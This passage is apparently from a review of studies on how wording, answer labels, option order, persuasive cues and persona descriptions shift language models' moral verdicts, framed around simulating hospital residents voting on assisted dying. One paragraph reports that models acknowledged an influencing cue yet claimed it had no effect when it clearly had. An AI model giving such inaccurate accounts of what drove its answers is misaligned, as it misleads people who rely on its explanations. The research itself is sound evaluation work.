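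Van Nuenen and Sachdeva separate such edits from the others for this reason, calling them "dilemma-augmenting". Across all posts, adding that other people thought the narrator was wrong raised narrator blame by 4.3 percentage points, and adding a protest of innocence raised it by 1.9 points. Admitting to a recurring habit ("This isn't the first time I've reacted this way") flipped 12.1% of verdicts, the most of any added sentence. It also most plainly adds a fact, so some of those flips were probably reasonable responses to new information.

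*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested cues more systematically by using each one in both directions. A model might have to choose between saving five young people and six old ones. It answered without any cue, then with a cue favouring the young, then with the same cue favouring the old. Without the third version, a researcher could not tell whether the model was following the cue or reacting to the mention of age.

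The audit covered DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B, with and without reasoning. The cues shifted choices by an average of 15.0 percentage points on these rescue problems, 17.7 on questions that test for social stereotypes, and 12.3 on everyday dilemmas. Rerunning the prompts without a cue shifted choices by 1.1 to 2.5 points. In an extreme case, DeepSeek chose one answer 47% of the time without a cue, but 2% or 95% of the time after one sentence about which group "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour, depending on the group named.

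Cues sometimes had the opposite of their intended effect. DeepSeek normally saved the six old people rather than the five young ones, but a cue to save the old made it save the young in six runs out of eight. The share of statistically significant effects that opposed the cue was 17.7% on the rescue problems, 10.5% on the stereotype questions and almost zero on the everyday dilemmas. Blandfort and colleagues then asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78% of the backfires they examined, the model identified the cue but said it had made no difference. A designer therefore can't find out whether a cue swayed the simulated Shirin's vote by asking her.

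The seven cues in this audit differ in content. A survey result is weak evidence about what other people think, and a doctor or a hospital board might properly give it some weight. "It would make me really happy if you favored" one group only applies pressure. Another cue describes the model as a member of one of the groups, which in a simulation would be persona content, not framing. The average of 12 to 18 points includes all of these cues, so it does not measure a pure framing effect.

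### "Should" and "should not"

Reversing a statement adds no information about the case, so a consistent model that agrees that a man should rob a store ought to disagree that he should not. Elkins and Chun (2026) tested this with 14 dilemmas in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asking 16 models to agree or disagree with each statement 30 times. Eight were American commercial models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 series. Four were Chinese (DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-8B), and four were small open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Granite and Phi families, with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

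Elkins and Chun counted a model as endorsing an action if it agreed with "should" or disagreed with "should not". By this measure, endorsement in the small models rose from 24% to 77% when the statement said "should not" instead of "should". In the American models it rose from 25% to 34%, and in the Chinese models it fell from 37% to 21%. In one dilemma, a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter has the chance to rob a store. The American models' endorsement of the robbery rose from 40% to 98%.

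The small models disagreed with "should not" 77% of the time, so they agreed with it 23% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with "should". They were giving the same answer, usually "disagree", to opposite statements, which is a serious failure but not a change of moral opinion.

The scoring also counts rejecting "he should not" as endorsing the action, although someone can reject it because they think the action is merely permissible. Elkins and Chun had people code 198 of the responses for the position each one took. Only one response called the action permissible but not required, so this possibility made little difference. But of 102 responses that the scoring counted as endorsements, 39 were not, and in 25 of those the model's reasoning opposed the action.

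Correcting for this changes the overall result. In the published agree-or-disagree figures, average endorsement across all 16 models appeared to rise from about 28% to 42% when the statement became negative. In the human coding, weighted to represent the whole set, genuine endorsement instead fell from 34% for "should" to 26% for "should not". The exact size of this fall is uncertain because the coded sample is small and contains relatively few answers to the plain "should" version. Still, much of the apparent endorsement of robbery seems to have come from reading a one-word answer too literally.

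Models from the same company could differ considerably in how much the wording changed their answers. Elkins and Chun measured the gap between each model's highest and lowest endorsement rates across four wordings. The gap was 18 points for GPT-5.1 but 37 for GPT-5.2, and 42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These gaps don't measure sensitivity to "not" alone, because two of the wordings also mention the goal, as in "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store." A model responding to that sentence may be judging whether to save the daughter as well as whether to rob the store.

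### Changing the instructions

A designer can also change the prompt around the story without editing the story itself. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared their standard prompt, which asks for a verdict and then an explanation, with three others. One asked for the explanation first, another moved the instructions into the system prompt, and the third gave the model the post without instructions. For the third, a language model then sorted each free-form reply into one of the five verdicts. The table shows how often the verdict on an unedited post differed from the verdict under the standard prompt.

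| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that instructions matter more than anything in the story. Their comparison supports this less than it seems to, because the instruction test used a different selection of posts. They drew equal numbers of posts from four kinds of verdict, based on GPT-4.1's answers. In the full collection, over half of the verdicts blame the other person, and those are by far the most stable. The instruction test therefore had a larger share of fragile cases, which would raise both its flip rates and its noise floor. Claude's 11% may be only slightly more than chance. The system-prompt version also shortened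 the definitions of the verdicts, so it changed more than the position of the text.

GPT-4.1's 39% is harder to dismiss because the model had the lowest noise floor of the four. Evidently, a model with a low noise floor can still be unsteady when the prompt changes.

Removing the instructions had the largest effect. The models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases under the standard prompt, but in 9.2% with no instructions. Many replies offered sympathy and practical advice instead of a judgment. This is a different task because the model wasn't told to assign blame, although the posts themselves usually ask for a verdict. For a simulated resident, the equivalent would be asking Joyce what she thinks about the hospital's plans and inferring her vote from the conversation.

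The 55% flip rate in the last column is uncertain because the sorting was unreliable. Two human readers agreed on the five-way verdict for about two thirds of the replies they checked, and the model that did the sorting agreed with them on only about half. The model put 40% of the replies in the "no verdict" category, while the human readers put 15% to 19% there, so some of the flips must be sorting errors. Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether the reply blamed the narrator at all.

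The fall in narrator blame is probably real despite these doubts. The sorting model found no verdict in 21% of the replies to unedited posts. Even if all of those replies did blame the narrator, the share blaming the narrator would be about 30%, still below 38.2%.

### Does reasoning help?

Models that reason before answering also change their verdicts when the instructions change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated the instruction test, without the free-form version, on o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and these models flipped 19.4% of their verdicts. The fairest comparisons are between models that share a base, and there the differences are small. Claude gave the same verdict under all three prompts for 69.2% of posts with extended thinking and 67.8% without it, and DeepSeek R1 did so for 61.3%, against 58.6% for V3. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more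 consistent than GPT-4.1 (78.4% against 58.9%), but the two differ in more than reasoning.

Verdicts were less stable when the models rechecked their conclusions, a sign of careful thought. When a model rechecked its conclusion in its reasoning under all three prompts, the verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never did. Different models tended to recheck on the same posts, which suggests that hard cases caused both the rechecking and the instability, so these figures don't show that rechecking does harm.

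Later results are more mixed. In Elkins and Chun's audit, Grok 4.1 had a gap of 20 points with reasoning and 47 without. Blandfort and colleagues found that, on the rescue problems, reasoning reduced the effect of social pressure by about 65% on average but more than tripled the effect of showing the model three example answers. In their reasoning, models often took the examples as clues to a hidden rule they were supposed to follow, which suggests why that effect grew. A designer who includes sample answers to show residents the right format could therefore also influence how they vote.

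### Naming a criterion

Prompts for moral panels often tell the participants what to consider, and this can favour one kind of answer. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, gave models 307 dilemmas, each with four options. Two were the original opposing choices, the third was a compromise between them, and the fourth changed the problem, for example by bringing in someone the first two ignored. The standard prompt asked models to choose the most appropriate option by considering whether each was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict.

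The researchers then varied these criteria for 12 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. With a neutral prompt, the models chose one of the two added options 49% of the time on average. When the prompt emphasised resolving the conflict, the average rose to 60%, with an increase in all 12 models. GPT-4o, among the most responsive, chose one of these options 41% of the time when the prompt mentioned only ethics and 59% when it mentioned resolving the conflict. For the hospital, a line asking residents to help settle the disagreement might be enough to change a yes to "yes, but only with a second doctor's approval".

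Who wrote the options may matter even more. People wrote the added options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Human participants chose an added option at nearly the same rate in both sets, 60% and 62%. The 15 models in the main experiment chose one 41% of the time when people had written it and 82% when GPT-5 had. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the two sets contain different dilemmas. But if the dilemmas in the GPT-5 set had been easier to settle with a third option, the human participants should have chosen those options more often too. A designer who lets a language model draft the policies for a panel to vote on should probably have a person rewrite some of them and see if the votes change.

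### From flip rates to a setup share

The setup share includes the effects of editing irrelevant details, moving the instructions, and choosing between "should" and "should not". It includes the effect of a persuasive cue only if the cue adds nothing that a resident could reasonably take into account. If the designer tells the residents that most local nurses support assisted dying, that is a fact about the case, so its effect doesn't count. The effect of naming a criterion does count, unless the board specifically wants to know which policy would do best by that criterion.

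None of these experiments measured a setup share, because almost all of them asked models for their own verdicts and did not compare different simulated people. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's figures allow a rough estimate of what it could be. Changing the viewpoint flipped 24.3% of verdicts, and a little over half of those flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, so blame changed in about 13% of all verdicts. Chance probably accounts for around 2 percentage points of that. Dividing the remaining 0.11 by four gives a combined setup and interaction variance of about 0.03.

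Suppose the hospital's residents were that sensitive to a rewording, and half of them approved with an average probability of 0.9 and the other half with 0.1. The setup share would then be about 15%. It would be about 40% with averages of 0.7 and 0.3, and over 70% with 0.6 and 0.4. For trivial edits, the share would be roughly 10% with averages of 0.7 and 0.3. A panel whose members disagree sharply could therefore keep most of its verdicts through a rewording that would decide the outcome for a panel whose members are all nearly undecided.

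## Do the order of the options and the form of the answer change the verdict?

Changing only the answers a model may choose from, while keeping the moral case and instructions the same, often changes the verdict. This has misled researchers about what models value.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined a study in which Takemoto gave language models "Moral Machine" problems. In each problem, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups survives. Takemoto labelled the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2". He reported that most models, like most people, favour saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

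Oh and Demberg reproduced the results for one small model, Llama 2 7B, almost exactly, using 50,000 scenarios. The model appeared to favour the elderly over the young, men over women, and people crossing against a red light over people obeying the law. When the researchers replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model's decisions changed, often to the opposite. Swapping the two original labels also changed its decisions notably.

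The scenarios were also flawed because the characteristics of the people at risk were unevenly spread across the two labels, which could make a preference for a label look like a moral preference. Hypothetically, if the young survive under Case 1 in 80% of scenarios and a model picks Case 1 60% of the time whatever it describes, the model will save the young in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%, of scenarios. A researcher would conclude that it slightly favours them. With balanced scenarios, Oh and Demberg found that some models had no significant preference on several characteristics and seemed to choose at random. In cases that posed no real dilemma, models stayed highly accurate under every version of the prompt.

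### Three reasons for a "yes"

Huang tested whether recent models have similar problems and tried to separate the causes. The study used 20 dilemmas on topics such as sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. Each offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping the rule. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations (combinations of a model and a reasoning setting), running 1.35 million trials, each a new conversation at temperature 1. The main results use 18 dilemmas because several models refused to answer the other two.

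Suppose the hospital's designer asks, "Do you approve of offering assisted dying? Answer only with yes or no." A "yes" may mean that the model favours the policy, the word "yes", or whichever answer the prompt lists first. All three would produce the same output, so one question isn't enough to distinguish them.

Asking the opposite question helps. Let $p_+$ be the probability of supporting the policy when the question is "Do you approve?", so that "yes" expresses support. Let $p_-$ be the probability of supporting it when the question is "Do you oppose?", so that "no" does. Huang then calculates

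$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1$$

$$b = p_+ - p_-$$

The stance, $z$, runs from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favour). The bias, $b$, is zero if the form of the question makes no difference.

If a simulated Joyce says "yes" 80% of the time when asked whether she approves and 60% of the time when asked whether she opposes, then $p_+$ is 0.8 and $p_-$ is 0.4. Her stance is 0.2, mildly in favour, and her bias is 0.4. A board that asked only the first question would record 80% support, and one that asked only the second would record 40%.

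The bias $b$ also gives the overall share of "yes" answers across the two questions, which is $(1 + b)/2$, or 70% for Joyce. A consistent person's share is always 50%, because they say "yes" to one question exactly as often as "no" to the other. Cheung, Maier and Lieder, whose dilemmas Huang reused, had already found that models often give the same answer to both questions, far more often than people do.

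### Word and position

Joyce's bias might come from the word "yes" or from its place in the prompt. To separate them, Huang also asked each question with the answers reversed ("no or yes"). A pull towards the word "yes" stays the same when the order changes, while a pull towards the first answer now favours "no". So

$$b_{\text{yes first}} = b_{\text{word}} + b_{\text{position}}$$

$$b_{\text{no first}} = b_{\text{word}} - b_{\text{position}}$$

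Half the sum of these two biases is the effect of the word, and half the difference is the effect of position.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, −0.91 with "yes" first, meaning that it answered "no" about 95% of the time whether it was asked if it approved or if it opposed. Of this bias, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the second option. With "no" first, these preferences partly cancelled out, and the share of "no" answers fell to about 74%.

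If the six residents answered like this, the board would probably get a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote, but the result would depend on the verb in the question. The residents would reject assisted dying if asked "Do you approve?" and endorse it if asked "Do you oppose?"

Huang's software couldn't read all of Sonnet 4.5's answers, and only 43% of the planned sets of four questions had four readable answers. The estimates of how much of the effect comes from the word and how much from its position are therefore less certain than they look, but the overall tendency to say "no" is too strong to be in much doubt.

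### A preference for agreeing

Answering "yes" also means agreeing with the statement in the question, so yes-or-no questions can't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for agreeing. Huang therefore replaced the words with letters, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. The question can use "approve" or "oppose", either letter can stand for yes, and either can come first, which makes eight versions. Averaging how often the model agrees across all eight cancels its view of the case and any preference for a letter or a position. This leaves the preference for agreeing, which Huang calls verdict attachment. The score is 0 if the model agrees half the time and +1 if it always agrees.

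GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning would pass the ordinary check, which compares "approve" with "oppose" and always lists "yes" first. Its bias there was −0.08, which is compatible with zero. But its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest of all. Huang's figures imply that Luna's answers expressed approval in about 57% of cases and opposition in about 85%. The attachment was almost as large when numbers or plus and minus signs replaced the letters.

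The table compares five models without reasoning and with the most reasoning Huang tested for each. Negative numbers mean a pull towards "no" in the word column and towards the answer listed second in the position column.

| Model | Reasoning | Ordinary check | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
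| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | With | −0.42 | −0.28 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | With | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | None | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | With | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
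| GPT-5.4-mini | With | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.12 |

GPT-5.4-mini's results depended strongly on the choice of test. Without reasoning, the model was robust to changes in the form of yes-or-no questions, but it agreed with about 61% of the lettered questions.

Huang describes Luna's tendency to agree as a bias that the ordinary check hides. But Luna's yes-or-no answers were balanced, averaging about 48% "yes" over both orders. Either a bias against the word "yes" offsets the tendency to agree, or the tendency appears only when a symbol replaces the word. In both cases, a designer who asked Luna plain yes-or-no questions would get balanced answers on average, but the answers would lean towards agreement once they switched to letters.

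The size of the attachment also depends on the wording of the opposite question. In a follow-up, Huang rewrote the whole question so that agreeing meant supporting the other course of action, instead of just replacing "approve" with "oppose". Luna's attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is compatible with zero, so much of the original figure may reflect how readily Luna expresses opposition. The same rewrite increased the bias on the ordinary check for Sonnet 4.5 (−0.96) and Haiku 4.5 (−0.94).

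Having no view is a poor explanation for Sonnet 4.5's "no" to both questions. Someone with no view on assisted dying could honestly answer "no" both when asked whether they approve of it and when asked whether they oppose it. But if Sonnet 4.5 had no view, it should also have disagreed with both questions when it answered in letters, and its verdict attachment there was close to zero (though this figure covers only 11 dilemmas). It tended to choose B instead, whichever verdict B stood for. When Huang let the models answer in their own words, they almost always chose a side.

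### Which labels and which order?

Some models favor one letter over another. Opus 5 without reasoning chose B about 66% of the time, whichever answer B stood for, but had almost no preference between 1 and 2. Sonnet 4.5 also had a smaller preference between numbers than between letters, and its preference grew when the labels were words for yes and no, such as the Chinese words. Numbers may be safer than letters for these two models, but Luna had a somewhat stronger preference between numbers (−0.19) than between letters (−0.12).

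It is also hard to predict which position a model will favour. With "yes" and "no", Opus 5 without reasoning leaned towards the second answer (−0.09), but with letters it leaned towards the first (+0.09). Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning changed direction in the same way when plus and minus signs replaced the words. A designer who measures the order effect with one set of labels can't safely use it to correct answers given with another.

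After a correction for the number of comparisons, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one bias of this kind above 0.05 that was unlikely to be due to chance. The largest effects in the other three, the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, were between about 0.04 and 0.06.

### Why bias is largest near an even split

These averages depend on how strongly each model leans toward one course of action in the test dilemmas. Huang measured that lean by having the models rate how acceptable each course was instead of answering yes or no. Each dilemma had 24 versions of the rating question, which varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), which end of the scale meant "acceptable", the wording ("acceptable", "right" or "should"), and which of the two courses the model rated. The lean, $\theta$, is the average rating of the rule-breaking course minus that of the rule-keeping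 one, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Ratings also change with the form of the question, but less. Ratings for equivalent versions of a question typically differed by about 0.14 on a range from −1 to +1. Most of this difference came from the wording, and almost none came from whether the rating scale ran from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100.

Huang then fitted a curve that predicts yes-or-no answers from the ratings:

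$$p_\pm = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $m$, the susceptibility, measures how far the form of the question shifts the model's lean. The parameter $s$ measures how gradually the answers change from "against" to "in favour" as the lean changes, so a low $s$ means a decisive model.

If a model with $m = 0.1$ and $s = 0.2$ is evenly split on a dilemma ($\theta = 0$), its probability of support is 62% under one form of the question and 38% under the other, a bias of 0.24. If it leans clearly in favour ($\theta = 0.6$), the probabilities are 97% and 92%, a bias of 0.05. The same shift has less effect when the case is already decided.

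The contrast is more extreme in a very decisive model ($s = 0.03$) with the same susceptibility, where the bias is about 0.93 on the evenly split dilemma and practically zero on the other.

The models leaned very differently on the dilemma about assisted suicide. Luna without reasoning was almost undecided (+0.02), while Gemini 3 Flash strongly favoured breaking the rule (+0.93). A hospital that used Luna for this question would be relying on it where its answers are easiest to change.

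Huang tested the curve on ten new dilemmas with Haiku 4.5. The model first rated the dilemmas, and Huang recorded the curve's predictions before looking at any yes-or-no answers. The predicted average effect of the word was −0.44 and the observed effect was −0.49. For position, the figures were −0.37 and −0.32, and the old average would have been a more accurate prediction. For single dilemmas, the predictions correlated only weakly with the results (0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position). The curve explains why bias is concentrated on close cases, but designers can't yet use it to predict how large the bias will be on a particular question.

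### What reasoning changes

Reasoning reduced the largest biases. On the ordinary check, Sonnet 4.5 went from −0.91 to −0.22, Haiku 4.5 from −0.74 to −0.42, and Opus 5 from −0.32 to −0.04. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost removed the effect of position (−0.13 to −0.02) but barely changed the effect of the word (−0.15 to −0.16). Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 at low effort and +0.22 at high effort, but its result on the ordinary check barely changed, so a researcher using only that check would have concluded that reasoning did nothing. GPT-5.4-mini's bias rose from +0.01 to +0.19 at low effort and to +0.11 at high effort.

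The fitted curves suggest that some of the improvement came from greater decisiveness. Reasoning reduced Haiku's susceptibility to the word by 59%, but it reduced $s$ by about as much. The bias on an evenly split dilemma depends only on the ratio of $m$ to $s$, so Haiku's barely changed, from an estimated −0.50 without reasoning to −0.54 with it. Its average bias fell because fewer dilemmas left it undecided. The estimate with reasoning is uncertain, but it provides no evidence that reasoning would reduce Haiku's bias on dilemmas that still leave it undecided. Sonnet 4.5 became less biased on evenly split dilemmas as well as on average.

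Models also don't always reason when asked to. At low effort, Sonnet 5 did no reasoning on 99% of calls, and Luna did none on 61%. Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven tokens of its 8,000-token budget. A designer who wants to compare residents with and without reasoning should check how many reasoning tokens the model used.

The date of the run can also matter. Huang compared Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, under the same model name and with reasoning off. The measured effect of order roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, while the contrast between "approve" and "oppose" stayed at −0.27. The first figure rests on few questions, although two larger comparisons found a change in the same direction. Huang couldn't identify the cause. If the town's hospital board reran its panel two months later to check the result, changes in the service that runs the model could explain part of any difference.

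### Letting the model answer in its own words

If the answer words and labels cause the bias, a designer can leave them out. Huang showed the models each dilemma and its two possible courses of action, and asked them to state in their own words which one they would take, without using yes, no or a letter. A second language model then judged whether each answer chose the rule-breaking course, the rule-keeping course or neither.

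This worked better than van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment might suggest, where the model that sorted free-form replies often disagreed with human readers. Huang used judges from two companies on 23,035 answers, and both found a clear choice in 97.5% of them. The judges disagreed on 159 answers, always about whether the answer made a choice at all. Changing the order of the judge's own options didn't reverse any verdict.

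Huang also read 120 of the hardest answers without seeing the judges' decisions. Huang agreed with one judge on whether an answer made a choice in 88% of cases, and with the other in 78%. When Huang and a judge both saw a choice, they agreed on its direction in all but one comparison.

Much of the difference comes from the task, because Huang's models had to pick one of two stated courses. This makes the answers easy to classify but discourages conditional ones, such as Joyce saying yes only if a second doctor agrees. A judge would have to record that answer as either support or no clear choice, neither of which is quite accurate.

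The free-text verdicts agreed well with the ratings. Huang correlated the two across dilemmas within each configuration and found a median correlation of 0.87. The lowest was 0.77, for Luna without reasoning. The free-text verdicts correlated equally well with $z$, the stance that remains after combining the paired yes-or-no questions.

The correlation of 0.87 shows that the dilemmas ranked similarly across formats, from most to least support. It would be just as high if free text raised the model's support for every rule-breaking course by the same amount. The correlation is therefore somewhat useful to a board that wants to know which of several policies has the most support, but less useful for predicting whether a policy with 45% support in one format would get a majority in another.

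### Rankings that change with the order

Order can also change how a model ranks moral values. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short situations and asked which was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. If a model weighs these principles consistently, its choices should be transitive, so if it judges a betrayal worse than an injustice, and the injustice worse than an insult to authority, it should judge the betrayal worse than the insult.

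Wasson and colleagues compared seven principles in pairs, which makes 21 pairs for each of six sets of situations, ranging from the most to the least severe. They showed each of the resulting 126 pairs in both orders. With reasoning off, they read the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first token, rather than sampling answers. The same prompt always gives the same probabilities, so any difference between the two orders is an effect of order.

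Each of the 60 sets of choices came from one model at one level of severity, with the options in one order. In 36 of them, a single ranking could explain the choices, meaning that in every pair the model chose the higher-ranked violation as worse at least half the time. Reversing the order of the options changed whether a single ranking fitted in 8 of 30 comparisons. In 26 of the 30, it changed the ranking itself or, where no ranking fitted, which choices contradicted each other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with the same result in both orders at three of the six levels of severity.

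The figure of 26 out of 30 may overstate the effect. Two rankings of seven principles count as different even if only two neighbours swap places, which can happen when one nearly even choice moves from 51% to 49%. Many of the choices were not decisive, since only 8 of the 60 sets had a ranking that the model followed with at least 90% probability in every pair. But some changes were large. At one level of severity, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst violation with one order of the options and as the second least bad with the other.

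Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choices over both orders and all six levels of severity. This gave four of the five models a neat ranking with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, which is how most people rank them. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Some of this variation may be reasonable because the levels contain different situations, but the variation between orders is not, because both orders present the same pair of situations.

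### Without personas

None of the comparisons in this section asked the model to adopt a persona. Huang's main trials had no system prompt, except for a line about formatting for the Gemini models, and the main results exclude the few prompts that mentioned a persona. These experiments therefore measure how answer formats affect a model's own verdicts. They don't directly show how much formats would affect the verdicts of a persona such as Margaret or Ben.

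A persona would probably change the lean. According to the curve for Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the word would produce a bias of −0.50 in an evenly split resident and −0.23 in one strongly in favour (+0.8). The same susceptibility would then affect some residents more than others, an interaction between person and setup. If the descriptions gave Alan and Margaret firm views but included little about Tom, changing the format would mainly affect Tom's vote.

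The persona text might also change the susceptibility. Huang first ran Gemini 3 Flash through a command-line program that adds its own instructions to every prompt. The model's ratings with and without those instructions differed by an average of 0.34, which is large on that scale. If a few lines about being a helpful assistant can do that, a paragraph about Margaret's life might do more. It could also make the model give more weight to her reasons and less to the word "no".

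If personas didn't change the bias, the setup share would have a lower limit. With "approve" and "oppose" as the two setups, the setup and interaction variances add up to at least $b^2/4$, which is 0.21 for Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning. Since probabilities can't have a variance above 0.25, the setup share would be more than 80% for any panel. The minimum would be 18% for Luna answering in letters and almost zero for Opus 5 with maximum reasoning.

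## How much depends on who the simulated person is, and how much on how that person is described?

A good simulator's output would depend on what a persona description says about the person, not on how the description is formatted. Replacing one member of a simulated panel with a different person may legitimately change the panel's verdict, but rewriting "You are a retired nurse" as "Occupation: nurse (retired)" should not change it.

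A simulator can respond strongly to a persona's religion and still misrepresent religious people, so the size of a persona effect means little until someone compares it with the differences between real people.

### Changing the person

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) measures how much models' moral answers vary between personas. Fifteen models received the same 100 persona descriptions and answered the widely used Moral Foundations Questionnaire as each persona. On its 30 questions, respondents rate from 0 to 5 either how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong or how much they agree with a moral statement. Each model answered every question ten times per persona, at temperature 0.1.

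Let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average rating that persona $p$ gives to question $q$, and $\sigma_{pq}$ the standard deviation of that rating between runs. (A standard deviation is the square root of a variance.) Moral robustness is

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}, \qquad \bar\sigma = \text{the average of } \sigma_{pq} \text{ over all personas and questions}$$

and moral susceptibility is

$$S = \text{the average of } \tau_q \text{ over all questions}, \qquad \tau_q^2 = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{p}(\mu_{pq}-\bar\mu_q)^2$$

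where $\bar\mu_q$ is the average of $\mu_{pq}$ over the personas. Robustness is high if a persona gives the same rating every time, and susceptibility is high if different personas give different ratings.

Susceptibility was similar in all the models, ranging from about 0.66 to 1.04 points. Robustness ranged from about 3.3 (DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast) to 108 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), so ratings typically varied between runs by 0.3 points in the least robust models and by less than 0.01 in the most robust. Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness, measured on a logarithmic scale. The Claude models were the most robust, followed by Gemini and GPT, and Llama, DeepSeek and Grok were the least robust. Susceptibility showed no clear family pattern, and the two measures were unrelated across models.

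Even in the noisiest models, changing the persona moved ratings more than twice as far as rerunning the prompt. But neither measure tests the effect of changing the setup. Robustness in this sense reflects the noise floor, which is how much ratings vary when the same prompt is rerun, and a model with a low noise floor can still be sensitive to the form of the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the most repeatable ratings here, but without reasoning it had the largest bias in Huang's yes-or-no tests.

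The low temperature also matters, because it makes ratings vary between runs mainly when two ratings are almost equally likely. Costa and colleagues found that robustness falls quickly as the temperature rises, while susceptibility changes more moderately.

They conclude that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the later stage in which a company trains a model to behave as an assistant, and susceptibility mainly from the earlier training on text. This evidence is indirect, because models from one family usually share both stages. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison, using seven pairs of small open models from before and after post-training. Post-training multiplied the average strength of persona effects by between 0.76 and 4.96. So post-training can change susceptibility a great deal, at least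 in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that must choose between two answers.

Answering a questionnaire about moral values is also different from judging a specific case. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, four models judged 131 everyday dilemmas about relationships, taken from the same Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. The researchers chose dilemmas on which human judges had split evenly between blaming the poster and blaming the others involved. The models answered as personas, each with an age, a gender, a country, a social class, a political ideology and a personality, and rated the blame from 1 (strongly the poster's) to 5 (strongly the others').

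Ideology and personality had the largest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas most. Older personas blamed the author slightly more than younger ones, and male personas more than female or non-binary ones, while social class made no significant difference. Individual personas did reach opposite verdicts, but for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, the average rating of every group defined by a single attribute stayed below the neutral rating of 3.

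Other choices could do that. Qwen3-235B, the fourth model, more often blamed the others. Reversing the order of the two possible answers moved Llama's average from 2.71 to 3.05, but GPT-4o's only from 2.72 to 2.59. Telling GPT-4o to imagine being the author raised its average to 3.30, and telling it to imagine being the other party lowered it to 1.82. Asking Joyce to imagine that she is the patient, instead of asking her as a resident of the town, could easily change her vote more than giving her a different age or nationality would.

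When personas that disagreed then debated, libertarian ones reached agreement most often, while authoritarian ones argued for longer and agreed less often. Personas low in openness or agreeableness also agreed less often, but when they did agree, it was more often on the position they had started with.

The personality results are partly built into the descriptions. The text for low openness says that the person has conservative views and doesn't like to be challenged, while the text for high openness says that the person has liberal views. The text for low agreeableness describes someone immoral and selfish, and the text for high agreeableness describes "a moral compass". A model whose persona refuses to change its mind under such instructions is doing roughly what the designer asked. These effects show that the models follow descriptions but reveal little about how personality affects moral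 judgment.

The instructions for judging a dilemma go further and require the reasoning to reflect every aspect of the persona's identity, from age to social class. Nationality may not affect how a real Brazilian judges whether someone should have gone to a friend's wedding, but a model simulating a Brazilian has to give it some role.

### A faithful person or a stereotype?

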